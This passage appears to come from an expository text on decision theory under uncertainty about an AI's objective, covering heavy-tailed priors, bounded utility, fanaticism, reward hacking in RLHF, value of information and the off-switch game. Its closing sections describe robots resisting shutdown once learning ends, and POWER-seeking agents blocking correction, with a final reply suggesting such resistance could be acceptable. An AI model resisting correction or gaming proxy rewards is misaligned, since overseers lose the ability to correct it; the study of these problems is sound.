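where k measures how sharply the earnings curve downwards. For the speed-and-care robot, k is 1 if we measure angles in radians. A miss of 10° costs 0.015 by this formula and by the exact one. This is why the best specification for the density that peaked at 30° was about 40°, which is the mean of that density. If k differs between candidates, the best choice is a weighted mean that counts the candidates with larger k more heavily, so the choice of scale matters here too.

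The approximation gets worse for large misses. At 90° it gives a loss of 1.23, although the robot can't lose more than 1. Houlding and colleagues have a similar example, in which an investor decides whether to buy a second futures contract after seeing the return on the first. Under her actual utility function, she should buy if the first return is above about −1.3. A quadratic approximation of that function adds an upper limit of about 47.6, above which she should not buy. Returns that high are extremely unlikely in their example, so the error is harmless there, but this kind of error could harm a designer who believes large misses are possible.

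The formula also assumes that a slightly different specification leads to slightly different behaviour. On the flat edge from the last section, where speed and care add up to at most 1, the robot produces only speed if the specification is below 45° and only care if it is above. If the true θ is 40°, a specification of 0° misses by 40° but gives zero regret. If the true θ is 46°, a specification of 44° misses by only 2° but gives a regret of 0.025. The size of the miss is a poor guide to regret in this case, so it's better to compare the possible actions directly.

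The loss follows a different pattern when the designer leaves out something essential. Suppose the robot also needs a battery reserve, z, and can have any mix of x, y and z with x² + y² + z² at most 1. The specification is x + y plus some weight times z. The true value of the robot's work could be x + y + z, in which case more of one good can make up for a shortage of another, or x·y·z, in which case the work is worth nothing if any of the three is missing.

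| Weight on reserve | Loss if the truth is x + y + z | Loss if the truth is x·y·z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 82% |
| 0 | 18% | 100% |

Both losses are roughly quadratic when the weight is close to 1, so a designer who tests only small changes to the weight could easily conclude that the reserve isn't very important. The difference between the two losses is obvious only when the weight is far too low, and a designer who never thought of the reserve has in effect given it a weight of zero.

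A strict requirement is harsher because even a near miss can lose everything. Suppose the work is worth x + y if the reserve is at least some level, and nothing otherwise. The designer thinks the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. If she aims for the mean, 0.45, the robot does work worth 1.26 half the time and fails the other half, for an average of 0.63. If she aims for 0.6, it always succeeds and the work is worth 1.13. The best reserve is therefore at the top of her range, because any shortfall would make the work worthless and the extra reserve takes away only a little speed and care.

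If she isn't sure that the reserve matters at all, she can account for that doubt. Suppose the robot either needs a reserve of 0.6 or doesn't need one. Including the reserve gives her 1.13 in both cases, while leaving it out gives her 1.41 if the reserve isn't needed and nothing if it is. She should include it if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it's needed.

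## Unbounded utility and heavy-tailed priors

If the robot misses its reserve, the designer loses all of the robot's work, but that work was never worth more than 1.41. Most of the calculations so far have had a similar limit on how much a candidate objective can put at stake. Without a limit, a designer can hold a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) and still get an average that is infinite or doesn't exist.

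### A weight with a heavy tail

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between two goods. A unit of the first good is worth w and a unit of the second is worth 9, but the designer isn't sure what w is. She thinks it is at least 1, and that it exceeds any larger number t with probability t^(−k). The smaller k is, the more probability she gives to very large values of w. Each value of w gives a candidate objective, wx + 9y, where x and y are the amounts of the first and second goods.

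The average weight is 1 plus the area under t^(−k) from 1 to infinity. This total is k/(k − 1) when k is above 1. At k = 1.1 it is 11, which is more than 9, so the agent should put everything on the first good.

However, the designer also thinks that w has a 50% chance of being below 1.9 and only a 9% chance of being above 9. The average is high because half of it comes from the tail above 1,000, which has a total probability of 0.0005. If she estimated the average by drawing 1,000 values from her prior, there would be a 61% chance that none of them was above 1,000. In that case her estimate would be about 5.5 on average, and she would usually choose the second good.

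She might decide that weights above 1,000 are absurd and count them as 1,000. This changes w in only one case in 2,000, but it lowers the average to 6.0, so the agent now puts everything on the second good. At k = 1, the area under the curve is infinite, and the average with a cap of C is 1 + ln C, which grows without limit as C rises.

| Cap on w | Average at k = 1.1 | Average at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
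| 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 million | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| 1 billion | 9.7 | 21.7 |
| None | 11 | Infinite |

The agent switches to the first good when the cap exceeds about 3,000 if k = 1, or about 9.8 million if k = 1.1. Few designers would have a firm opinion on whether the largest conceivable weight is 2,000 or 4,000, but at k = 1 the choice depends on it. Removing the cap doesn't help much, because the choice then depends on whether k is below 1.125. Even with 100 exact observations of similar weights, a designer's estimate of k would have a standard error of about 0.11.

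A heavy tail can also come from the choice of scale. The ratio of the speed-and-care robot's weight on care to its weight on speed is tan θ. Under the uniform prior over angles, this ratio exceeds a large number t with probability about 0.64/t. So if the designer rescales every candidate to give speed a weight of 1, the average weight on care is infinite. If she gives care a weight of 1 instead, the average weight on speed is infinite. On the original scale, both averages are 0.637.

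### When the average is infinite or undefined

At k = 1 without a cap, every option that includes any of the first good has infinite expected utility. Suppose one option puts 1% of the effort into the first good and 99% into the second, and another puts 1% into the first good and wastes the rest. The first option is worth 8.91 more whatever w is, but both have infinite expected utility, so maximizing expected utility gives the agent no reason to avoid the waste.

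This is a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli introduced in a letter of 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the player gets 2ⁿ. Each possible value of n adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. The chance of getting more than t is between 1/t and 2/t, which is almost the same tail as w has at k = 1. If the prize is money, the average utility can still be finite, because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. But this doesn't apply if the prizes are amounts of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the Petrograd game, which pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game for every sequence of tosses. The Petrograd game seems clearly better, but both averages are infinite.

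An average can also fail to exist. In the Pasadena game, a fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss n. The player gains 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The contributions to the average are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69. If we take two losses after every gain, they come to about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The rules of the game don't determine which order to use.

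The designer has this problem if she doesn't know whether the first good is beneficial or harmful. Suppose the size of w has the k = 1 distribution and its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average is 0 if she caps w at 1,000 in both directions, but 3.5 if she caps gains at a million and losses at 1,000.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the rule instead of limiting utility. Mark Colyvan proposes averaging the difference between two options across the possible states. Under this rule, the agent correctly prefers the Petrograd game to the St Petersburg game and doesn't waste effort. But if both goods have independent weights with k = 1, the difference between them has a heavy tail on each side and no average. Kenny Easwaran suggests using a "weak" expectation, which is roughly the value that the average payoff is increasingly likely to be near as the number of plays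 grows. The Pasadena game has one, but the weight with an unknown sign doesn't, because the average of many draws never settles near one value.

Others would ignore very small probabilities. In the k = 1 example, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% of weights leaves an average of about 6.9, so the agent chooses the second good. Ignoring only the most extreme millionth leaves an average of about 13.8, so the agent chooses the first. The threshold therefore causes the same difficulty as the cap.

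### Savage's axioms and bounded utility

If utility has finite upper and lower limits, every option has a finite expected utility, and none of these games causes trouble. The philosopher Vann McGee has argued for bounded utility, and the foundations of the theory also support it. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms concern a person's preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms also imply bounded utility, which Savage hadn't foreseen.

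Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, roughly because they require a preference between any two acts, however strange. If utility were unbounded, some acts would have the payoffs of the St Petersburg game, and their expected utility would be infinite. Suppose we improve the prize for heads on the first toss and leave the others alone. By Savage's sure-thing principle, we ignore states where two acts have the same result, so the new act must be strictly better. But both acts have infinite expected utility, so expected utility can't represent this preference. By Savage's theorem, expected utility represents every preference that satisfies the axioms, so such acts can't exist.

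Wakker thinks the mistake is to demand a complete ranking of all acts, and he knows of no sensible way to rank all acts with infinite expected utility. His version of Savage's theory requires a person to rank all acts with finitely many consequences. It also covers other acts with finite expected utility, as long as some of their capped versions are available. He keeps Savage's other postulates and adds truncation-continuity, which expresses in terms of preferences that a high enough cap reduces a finite average by as little as we like.

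For w at k = 1.1, a cap of C lowers the average by 10·C^(−0.1). This reduction goes to zero as C grows, but it is still 0.1 when C is 10²⁰. At k = 1, any cap lowers the average by an infinite amount. Wakker's theory therefore covers the prior with k = 1.1, along with familiar ones such as the normal distribution, but not the prior with k = 1. So boundedness follows from Savage's axioms taken together, and someone who doubts that every act can be ranked can keep unbounded utility. But at k = 1.1 she will still put everything on the first good because of weights that she thinks will almost certainly never occur.

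### What a bound costs

An agent with bounded utility is nearly indifferent between outcomes whose utilities are close to the bound. Suppose an outcome of value v has utility 1 − e^(−v/1000), which approaches but never reaches 1. The agent would then prefer a certain 5,000, with utility 0.993, to a 99% chance of any larger amount, because that chance can't have an expected utility above 0.99. If utility instead stopped rising at a value of 1,000, the agent would be indifferent between 2,000 and 2 billion.

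In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that all the alternatives to this also have serious problems. They imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%, which seems an excellent trade. She makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had a probability below 10⁻²¹ of working.

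Anyone who evaluates such gambles must be timid, be reckless, or deny transitivity. A timid person sometimes refuses to lower the chance of a payoff very slightly, however much larger the payoff would become. A reckless person gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Someone who denies transitivity accepts that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. For someone who is never timid, a series of gambles can lead from a certain good to a tiny chance of an enormous one, with each gamble better than the one before. By transitivity, the last gamble is then better than the first, which makes her reckless.

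Someone who maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound. If value is unbounded, then for any outcome x and any probability p above zero, some outcome y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so she prefers a chance p of y to x for certain. If value instead stops rising at 1,000 years, she takes the devil's first three swaps and refuses the fourth.

Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on the value of years of happy life may be plausible, although they doubt it, and they find a lower limit on badness especially hard to accept. An additional year of suffering seems no less bad when many others came before it. An agent whose utility is near a lower bound would hardly care about making a disaster worse.

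A bound on total value can also make choices depend on distant events. Suppose the total value of the world can't exceed 1,000, and an agent must choose between producing 500 for certain and a 60% chance of producing 1,000. If the world contains nothing else of value, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 600 rather than 500. Now suppose the agent learns that a vanished civilisation already contributed 500. The safe option brings the total to 1,000, while the gamble gives an expected total of 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800. The agent should now choose the safe option, but it seems odd that the choice should depend on what a vanished civilisation did.

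The curve 1 − e^(−v/1000) avoids this problem when the background is known, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome shrinks all utility gaps by the same factor. But it has no lower bound, so an agent that uses it is reckless about losses.

### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept recklessness, or something close to it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends "Fanaticism", the view that any tiny probability of a sufficiently large value is better than a certainty of a modest one. In Wilkinson's example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life by distributing bednets, or to speculative research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better,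 and his arguments don't assume that we should maximise expected value.

Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so our long shots have no time to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and over enough choices even very long shots succeed.

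One of his positive arguments has the same structure as the devil's deals. He grants that someone could resist it by denying that a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance. His next argument is meant to make that denial harder to accept. It uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. Bounded utility violates this principle. With the utility 1 − e^(−v/1000), a 90% chance of 2 is better than a certain 1, but if we multiply all the values by more than about 2,200, the certain option is better.

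An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million can satisfy Scale Independence without being fanatical. But then a chance slightly above one in a million can outweigh a certain good, while one slightly below counts for nothing. Wilkinson thinks that anyone who rejects Fanaticism must either give up Scale Independence or accept an absurd sensitivity to tiny differences like these.

He also argues that people who reject Fanaticism must let remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt, affect their choices. In many cases, they must also rank options in a way they already know they would change if they learned more.

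But someone who maximises unbounded expected value can have a similar problem. Suppose she holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. She knows before she looks at the result that it will be finite, and that she will therefore swap it for a fresh ticket, even if she has to give up 1 unit to do so. Yet a plan to look and then swap gives her the same gamble she started with, minus 1 unit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories in general, whether or not they use expected utility, conflict with plausible dominance principles. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's argument about learning more and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about remote events.

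Another reply is to give up complete rankings, as Wakker did for a different reason. According to an online *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks sceptics should adopt "permissivism", which allows a person's preferences to be incomplete in a way that is neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. This leaves open what a designer's machine should do when it has to choose.

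Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) draws a more general lesson from the devil's deals, which is that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, as they have done for most of history. A machine that only maximises its specification can't do this unless its designer has arranged for it, so the designer has to decide in advance how the machine will handle tiny chances of enormous values.

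Wilkinson's case is weaker for many of the objectives a designer would write down. It concerns moral value, on the view that each additional good life adds the same amount to the total. He agrees that Scale Independence can fail for things that are useful only as a means, such as dollars or apples, because the hundredth apple may matter less than the first. The same is probably true of speed and care, so a household robot's designer can cap their value without taking a position on the value of the far future.

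### Capping the weights or the total

Bounding each candidate separately doesn't guarantee a finite average. In the example of the two goods, every candidate is bounded, because with one unit of effort the agent can't produce more than the larger of w and 9. But the average at k = 1 is infinite because these bounds have no common ceiling. The designer can guarantee a finite average by using the same finite limits for all candidates, as range normalisation does. At k = 1.1, the second good would then score 0.96 on average and the first 0.33.

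A single unbounded candidate can undo this. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent that handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility must be reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that value stops at 1,000 and 1% sure that value has no limit. It would give up a certain 1,000 for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵, because the unbounded candidate alone contributes 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10,000 to the average. Some approaches to uncertainty about values avoid this problem, but simple averaging on a common scale does not.

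The designer could also leave the weights alone and cap the total value of what the agent produces. At k = 1, a cap of 1,000 on the weight leads the agent to put everything on the second good, because 7.9 is less than 9. With a cap of 1,000 on the total, putting a share x on the first good has an expected value of

9(1 − x) + x·[1 + ln((991 + 9x)/x)].

This is highest at about x = 0.12, where it equals 9.12. With so small a share on the first good, the total reaches the cap only if w is above about 8,100, so more of the tail affects the total. The agent hedges, even though none of the original candidates favoured a mixture.

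In a task with many steps, the return can exceed the limit on each step's reward. If each step's reward is at most 1 and the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, the return can reach 100. If the task can go on forever and the agent doesn't discount later rewards, the return has no limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors in language models

Developers often train language models with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible answers, developers fit a reward model to their judgements, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, so developers also penalise the language model for drifting away from the base model it started as. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

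KL(P, Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q),

where Q is the base model's probability for each answer and P is the new model's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso ask whether this penalty protects the true objective when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail.

They prove that it may not. If the reward across the base model's answers has a heavy tail, then some new model has an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Their new model copies the base model, except that it raises the total probability of answers with a reward above some threshold t to a value proportional to 1/t. Suppose the rewards are distributed like w at k = 1.1, so that the base model's average reward is 11, and let the new probability be 10/t.

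| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 115 | 0.020 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 118 | 0.000027 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 120 | 0.000000034 |

In the last row, the new model is almost indistinguishable from the base model, but its average reward is 11 times as high because of one answer in 100 million. If the extreme rewards are errors and the true utility has a light tail, the new model is hardly more useful than the base model. If rewards followed a normal distribution instead, a KL divergence of 0.000027 could raise the average by at most 0.007 standard deviations.

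The three also prove that if the true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit. Independence matters, as they show with an example in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility, but errors occur only when true utility is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come from large errors on mediocre answers, so selecting for them yields no more true utility than average.

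They then measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that a chat model had continued from a few random tokens. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score unusually high. A model that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

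So these two reward models don't seem to have the heavy tails that the theorem requires. The evidence about the errors is indirect, because nobody observes them separately from the true utility, and the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the models in the table, since many other models also score well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that earlier experiments found true performance falling under heavy optimisation, and suggests that errors and utility weren't independent in those cases.

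### Bounded rewards in training

Bounding the reward for each answer rules out the models in the table. If no answer can score above 1,000, the rare answers in the last row add only 0.00001 to the average. Bounding the average reward instead would not work, because a model could reach the limit through a few enormous scores and then reduce its KL penalty by staying close to the base model.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested bounded rewards in language-model training. Lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises without a matching improvement in the answers. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward but raising the model's win rate in comparisons. S-shaped reward functions centred on the base model's typical reward did best, because they are steepest where training starts and flatten later.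 A function that rose slowly at first and then abruptly produced a lower win rate early in training and reward hacking later.

Another approach is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α,

(1/(α − 1))·log Σ P^α·Q^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α goes to 1, and for larger α it penalises a model more for making any rare answer much more likely. They prove that for α above 1, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^b) for some positive b, up to constants. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as t^(−k). For the models in the table, the divergence of order 2 still goes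 to zero as t grows, and at k = 1.1 the order would have to be above 11 to limit the average reward.

Their experiments used a small reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a stronger reward model to check the results. The ordinary rewards looked light-tailed, so the researchers made the tail heavier by raising the scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs, which doesn't change how the answers rank. With a KL penalty, the small model's reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score was much more stable and typically levelled off. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that reward models have heavy tails in normal use, and the stronger model is only a proxy for human judgement.

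Some developers clip the penalty rather than the reward, limiting log(P/Q) for each sampled answer so that a few extreme ratios don't dominate the estimate. According to the theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), this clipping reduces noise but changes the objective, and more data doesn't remove the resulting mismatch.

Clipping the reward can change the objective in the same way. Programs that learn Atari games often receive score changes clipped to between −1 and 1, in many cases without much harm. But as *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. If its rewards were clipped at the equivalent of a $1,000 gain or loss, it would treat losing $1 million as no worse than losing $1,000.

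## Acting before or after learning which objective is right

A designer who sets the speed-and-care robot to 45° today earns 0.900 on average. If she first learned whether θ is below or above 45°, she would choose 22.5° or 67.5° and miss θ by at most 22.5°. She would then earn 2·sin 22.5° divided by π/4, or 0.974, on average. If she could learn θ exactly, she would earn 1.

The value of information is the resulting rise in her best expected utility, so the first answer is worth 0.074 and learning θ exactly is worth 0.100. Halving the range a second time would raise her best expected utility to 0.994, and a third time to 0.998. Each halving adds about a quarter of what the previous one added, so the first question gives her about three quarters of the possible benefit.

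### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Suppose a question has possible answers k with probabilities P(k), and write EU(a | k) for the expected utility of act a given answer k. Someone who acts now has to choose the same act for every answer, so the most she can expect is

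max over a of Σ P(k)·EU(a | k).

Someone who asks first can choose a different act for each answer, so she expects

Σ P(k)·[max over a of EU(a | k)].

The second amount is at least as large as the first because she could always ignore the answer. It is strictly larger if no single act is best for every answer with positive probability.

We can draw this proof for the robot. Each candidate is an arrow of length 1 in direction θ. Under the uniform prior, the average arrow points at 45° and has length 0.900, which is what the best specification earns. The question about halves splits this average into two arrows, one at 22.5° and one at 67.5°, each with length 0.487 after weighting by its probability. Laid end to end, the two arrows reach the same point as the single arrow, so their total length of 0.974 can't be less than 0.900.

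Learning more about θ is worth nothing if it doesn't change which specification the designer chooses. Suppose she can learn only whether θ is between 30° and 60°. If it is, her best specification is 45°. If it isn't, θ is equally likely to be near either end, and her best specification is still 45°, which she would have chosen without asking.

Skyrms spells out other conditions the proof needs. One is that finding out must not change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago. Another is that the person must expect to use the information properly. Someone who expects a "mindworm" to make her believe the opposite of whatever she observes has no reason to look.

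Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when someone expects only to become more or less confident, or even just to think about the problem, rather than to get a definite answer, as long as her present beliefs equal the average of the beliefs she expects to have later. This follows because the best achievable expected utility is a convex function of her beliefs, meaning that its average over several possible beliefs is never below its value at their average.

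### What an answer is worth

The value of an answer depends on how well the designer can do without it. If speed and care can add up to at most 1, every mix on the flat edge earns 0.637 under the uniform prior. If she learned θ first, she would choose pure speed below 45° and pure care above it, and earn 0.900. Learning θ is therefore worth 0.264, compared with 0.100 on the quarter-disc, because the flat edge offers no good compromise. Asking whether θ is above or below 45° is enough to gain the full 0.264, since her choice depends only on that.

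The same is true of Jill's three drugs. Although the stakes are high, finding out which drug is the cure would only raise her result from 0.8 to 1, because she can prescribe the safe drug without knowing. If she had to prescribe one of the other two, finding out would raise her expected result by 50.5.

We can also calculate how much it is worth to ask Alice about her flight. If an hour of Alice's time is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0.10 to $4, the two-hour flight costs her an average of $10.10 in money and time. If the assistant first learns what an hour is worth to her, it can choose the best flight for that value, and the average cost falls to $9.38. Asking is therefore worth up to $0.72, or about 21 minutes of her time at the average rate.

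### When waiting pays

Waiting for an answer usually reduces the total reward. Suppose the robot stands idle until the designer learns θ, and she discounts later rewards by 1% per step. A delay of n steps then multiplies the robot's total reward by 0.99ⁿ. On the quarter-disc, waiting for the exact answer is worthwhile if 0.99ⁿ is above 0.900, which allows a delay of up to 10 steps. On the flat edge, 0.99ⁿ has to be above only 0.637/0.900, or 0.707, so she can wait up to 34 steps.

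Knowing something about θ already makes it less valuable to learn more. If the designer on the quarter-disc already knows which half of the range θ is in, she should wait at most two more steps to learn its exact value.

She may not know when the answer will come. If it has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the average discount factor is

0.99p / (0.01 + 0.99p).

Waiting is then worthwhile on the quarter-disc if p is at least 9.1%, and on the flat edge if p is at least 2.4%. These thresholds correspond to average waits of 11 and 41 steps.

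But the robot can often act while the designer waits to learn θ. If she can change the specification later without any loss, she should set it to 45° now and correct it once she knows θ. She has to choose between acting and waiting only if acting now would make it harder to use what she learns.

### Uncertainty and caution

An agent that is unsure of its objective but expects to learn nothing more about it should maximise the average reward across the possible objectives, even when that means pursuing only speed instead of acting cautiously.

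The prospect of learning makes an agent hold back. One measure of how much it can expect to learn is the expected information gain, the average KL divergence of its later beliefs from its present ones. When a question places θ in one of several ranges, an answer with probability P provides log₂(1/P) bits, so the question about halves provides 1 bit. An agent that will be scored on a θ drawn from its prior already has a reason to look for evidence about θ, so it doesn't need a separate goal of gathering information.

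However, a question with higher information gain can have a lower value of information. Asking whether θ is between 30° and 60° provides 0.918 bits on average but is worth nothing, while asking whether θ is below 22.5° provides only 0.811 bits and is worth 0.055 on the quarter-disc. An agent has a reason to be cautious only if it might learn something that would change what it does.

This reason for caution weakens over time. With finitely many candidates, the expected information gains can't add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty, so they eventually become tiny. With a continuum, the agent could gain one bit of information at every step forever, because it can't determine θ exactly in a finite number of halvings. But all the halvings together are worth only 0.100, so most of the caution disappears after the first few.

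That may be harmless. A household robot doesn't have to work out the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. It matters more that the agent has a good idea of the true objective by the time it stops learning.

### Keeping options open until the answer arrives

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model how an assistant should act before a person reveals its true reward function. The assistant learns nothing about the reward until then, and it can't influence the time of the revelation, which may be random. They compare the assistant to the staff of an empty restaurant, who don't know what the next customer will order and so prepare to cook a range of dishes.

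Once the assistant knows the true reward, it should follow the best policy for it. The problem is to choose an interim policy. Write R̄ for the average reward, sᵢ for the situation at step i and γ for the discount factor. Write A(s) for the average, over all the candidates, of the most the assistant could earn from situation s if it knew which candidate was right. Their Theorem 2.7 is equivalent to the statement that an interim policy is worth the expected value of

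[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1)·R̄(s_(t−1))] + γ^t·A(s_t).

The bracket contains what the assistant earns before the revelation. The assistant can't yet tell the candidates apart, so only their average matters, as in the average-reward theorem. The last term is what it can expect to earn afterwards. To calculate A(s), we find the best result under each candidate and then average, whereas an agent that will never learn which candidate is right has to average first and then find the best result. Good's proof compares the same two orders. Turner and colleagues state the theorem with POWER, a rescaled version of A(s) that leaves out the reward of the current situation.

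The best interim policy therefore gives up some average reward to stay in situations from which the assistant could serve many objectives. If the assistant won't learn the right objective until much later, discounting makes the last term small, and the assistant should just maximise the average reward. It should do the same if all situations offer the same POWER. If every situation has the same average reward, only POWER matters.

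Theorem 2.9 covers the case where the revelation has the same probability p at every step. The best interim policy is then the best policy for an ordinary task with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p)·R̄(s) + p·A(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Having waited ten steps tells the assistant nothing about how much longer it will wait, so its policy doesn't need to depend on the time. This makes the problem much easier to solve, since planning with hidden information can be extremely hard in general. The theorem assumes that the possible rewards have fixed limits, which excludes heavy-tailed weights.

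For example, suppose our robot is on the flat edge and can permanently convert itself, in one step, into a speed machine or a care machine. Until it converts, it does light work worth 0.3 per step under every candidate. With 1% discounting, a robot that converts without knowing θ can expect 0.637 per step, or 63.7 in total. If it is still unconverted when it learns θ, it can expect 89.4 from then on. Theorem 2.9 gives the following values.

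| Chance of learning θ at each step | R′ if unconverted | R′ if converted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 2% | 2.08 | 1.90 |

The robot should convert at once if the chance is below about 1.3%, and stay unconverted if it is higher. For a robot that earns nothing while it waits, the threshold is 2.4%.

Turner and colleagues then used the model to test an existing method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP takes the agent's ordinary reward and subtracts a penalty for any change, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other objectives. In this test, those objectives were 20 randomly generated reward functions. The agent had to reach a goal square in each of two small gridworlds. In Options, the quickest route irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner. In Damage, the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth.

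The researchers compared AUP with an agent that optimised only the goal reward. Each agent acted for ten steps, and then the researchers calculated the most reward it could still earn under a true objective that neither agent had seen. They repeated this for 1,000 random objectives in each gridworld.

| Gridworld | AUP did better | Average advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 78% of the time | 15.59 | 10.27 |
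| Damage | 49% of the time | 1.22 | −0.03 |

The result for Damage is weak, and they don't know why the two differ. They also tried an objective that rewards reaching the goal and penalises the side effect. AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, which isn't surprising, because its designers built it to pass these tests. More interestingly, AUP lost only 2 and 20 points, respectively, under the reversed objective, which rewards the side effect and penalises reaching the goal.

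These experiments suggest that the score captures much of what people mean by avoiding side effects. They don't show that AUP is the best interim policy, and Turner and colleagues don't derive AUP from their model. The random test objectives came from the same distribution as the ones in AUP's penalty, and a designer's real uncertainty may be very different.

The fixed timing of the revelation is also an important assumption. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that seeks POWER in an environment it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it, or wander too far away for them to reach it easily.

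### Letting a person decide

In the off-switch game, a robot can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to a person, who can let it go ahead or switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) attributes the game to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that the robot's best choice depends on how rational the person is and how unsure the robot is about the person's utility.

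Suppose the robot thinks the value of its action to her is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she knows the value and always decides correctly, she will allow the action only when it is worth more than 0, so deferring to her is worth 0.667 on average. Her decision gives the robot information without reducing the payoff, so by Good's theorem, using it can't lower the expected value.

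She may make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

(1 − e)·0.667 − e·0.167,

which is more than 0.5 only if e is below 20%. Now suppose the robot has learned more and thinks the action is worth between −0.1 and 1.1. Acting is still worth 0.5 on average, but the robot should defer only if she makes mistakes less than 0.8% of the time. If it is certain that the action is worth more than 0, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of a mistake is a reason to go ahead without her.

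The problem of fully updated deference is that a robot unsure of its objective has a reason to let people switch it off only while it expects to learn more about the objective from them. Once it has learned everything it expects to, it will optimise the average of the remaining candidate objectives and treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, even if it is still uncertain which candidate is right.

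One reply is that the result could still be good. If the designer's prior was right and the robot updated it correctly, she would want the robot to maximise expected utility, even if it resists being switched off. The robot would be aligned with her goals but not corrigible (willing to accept correction).

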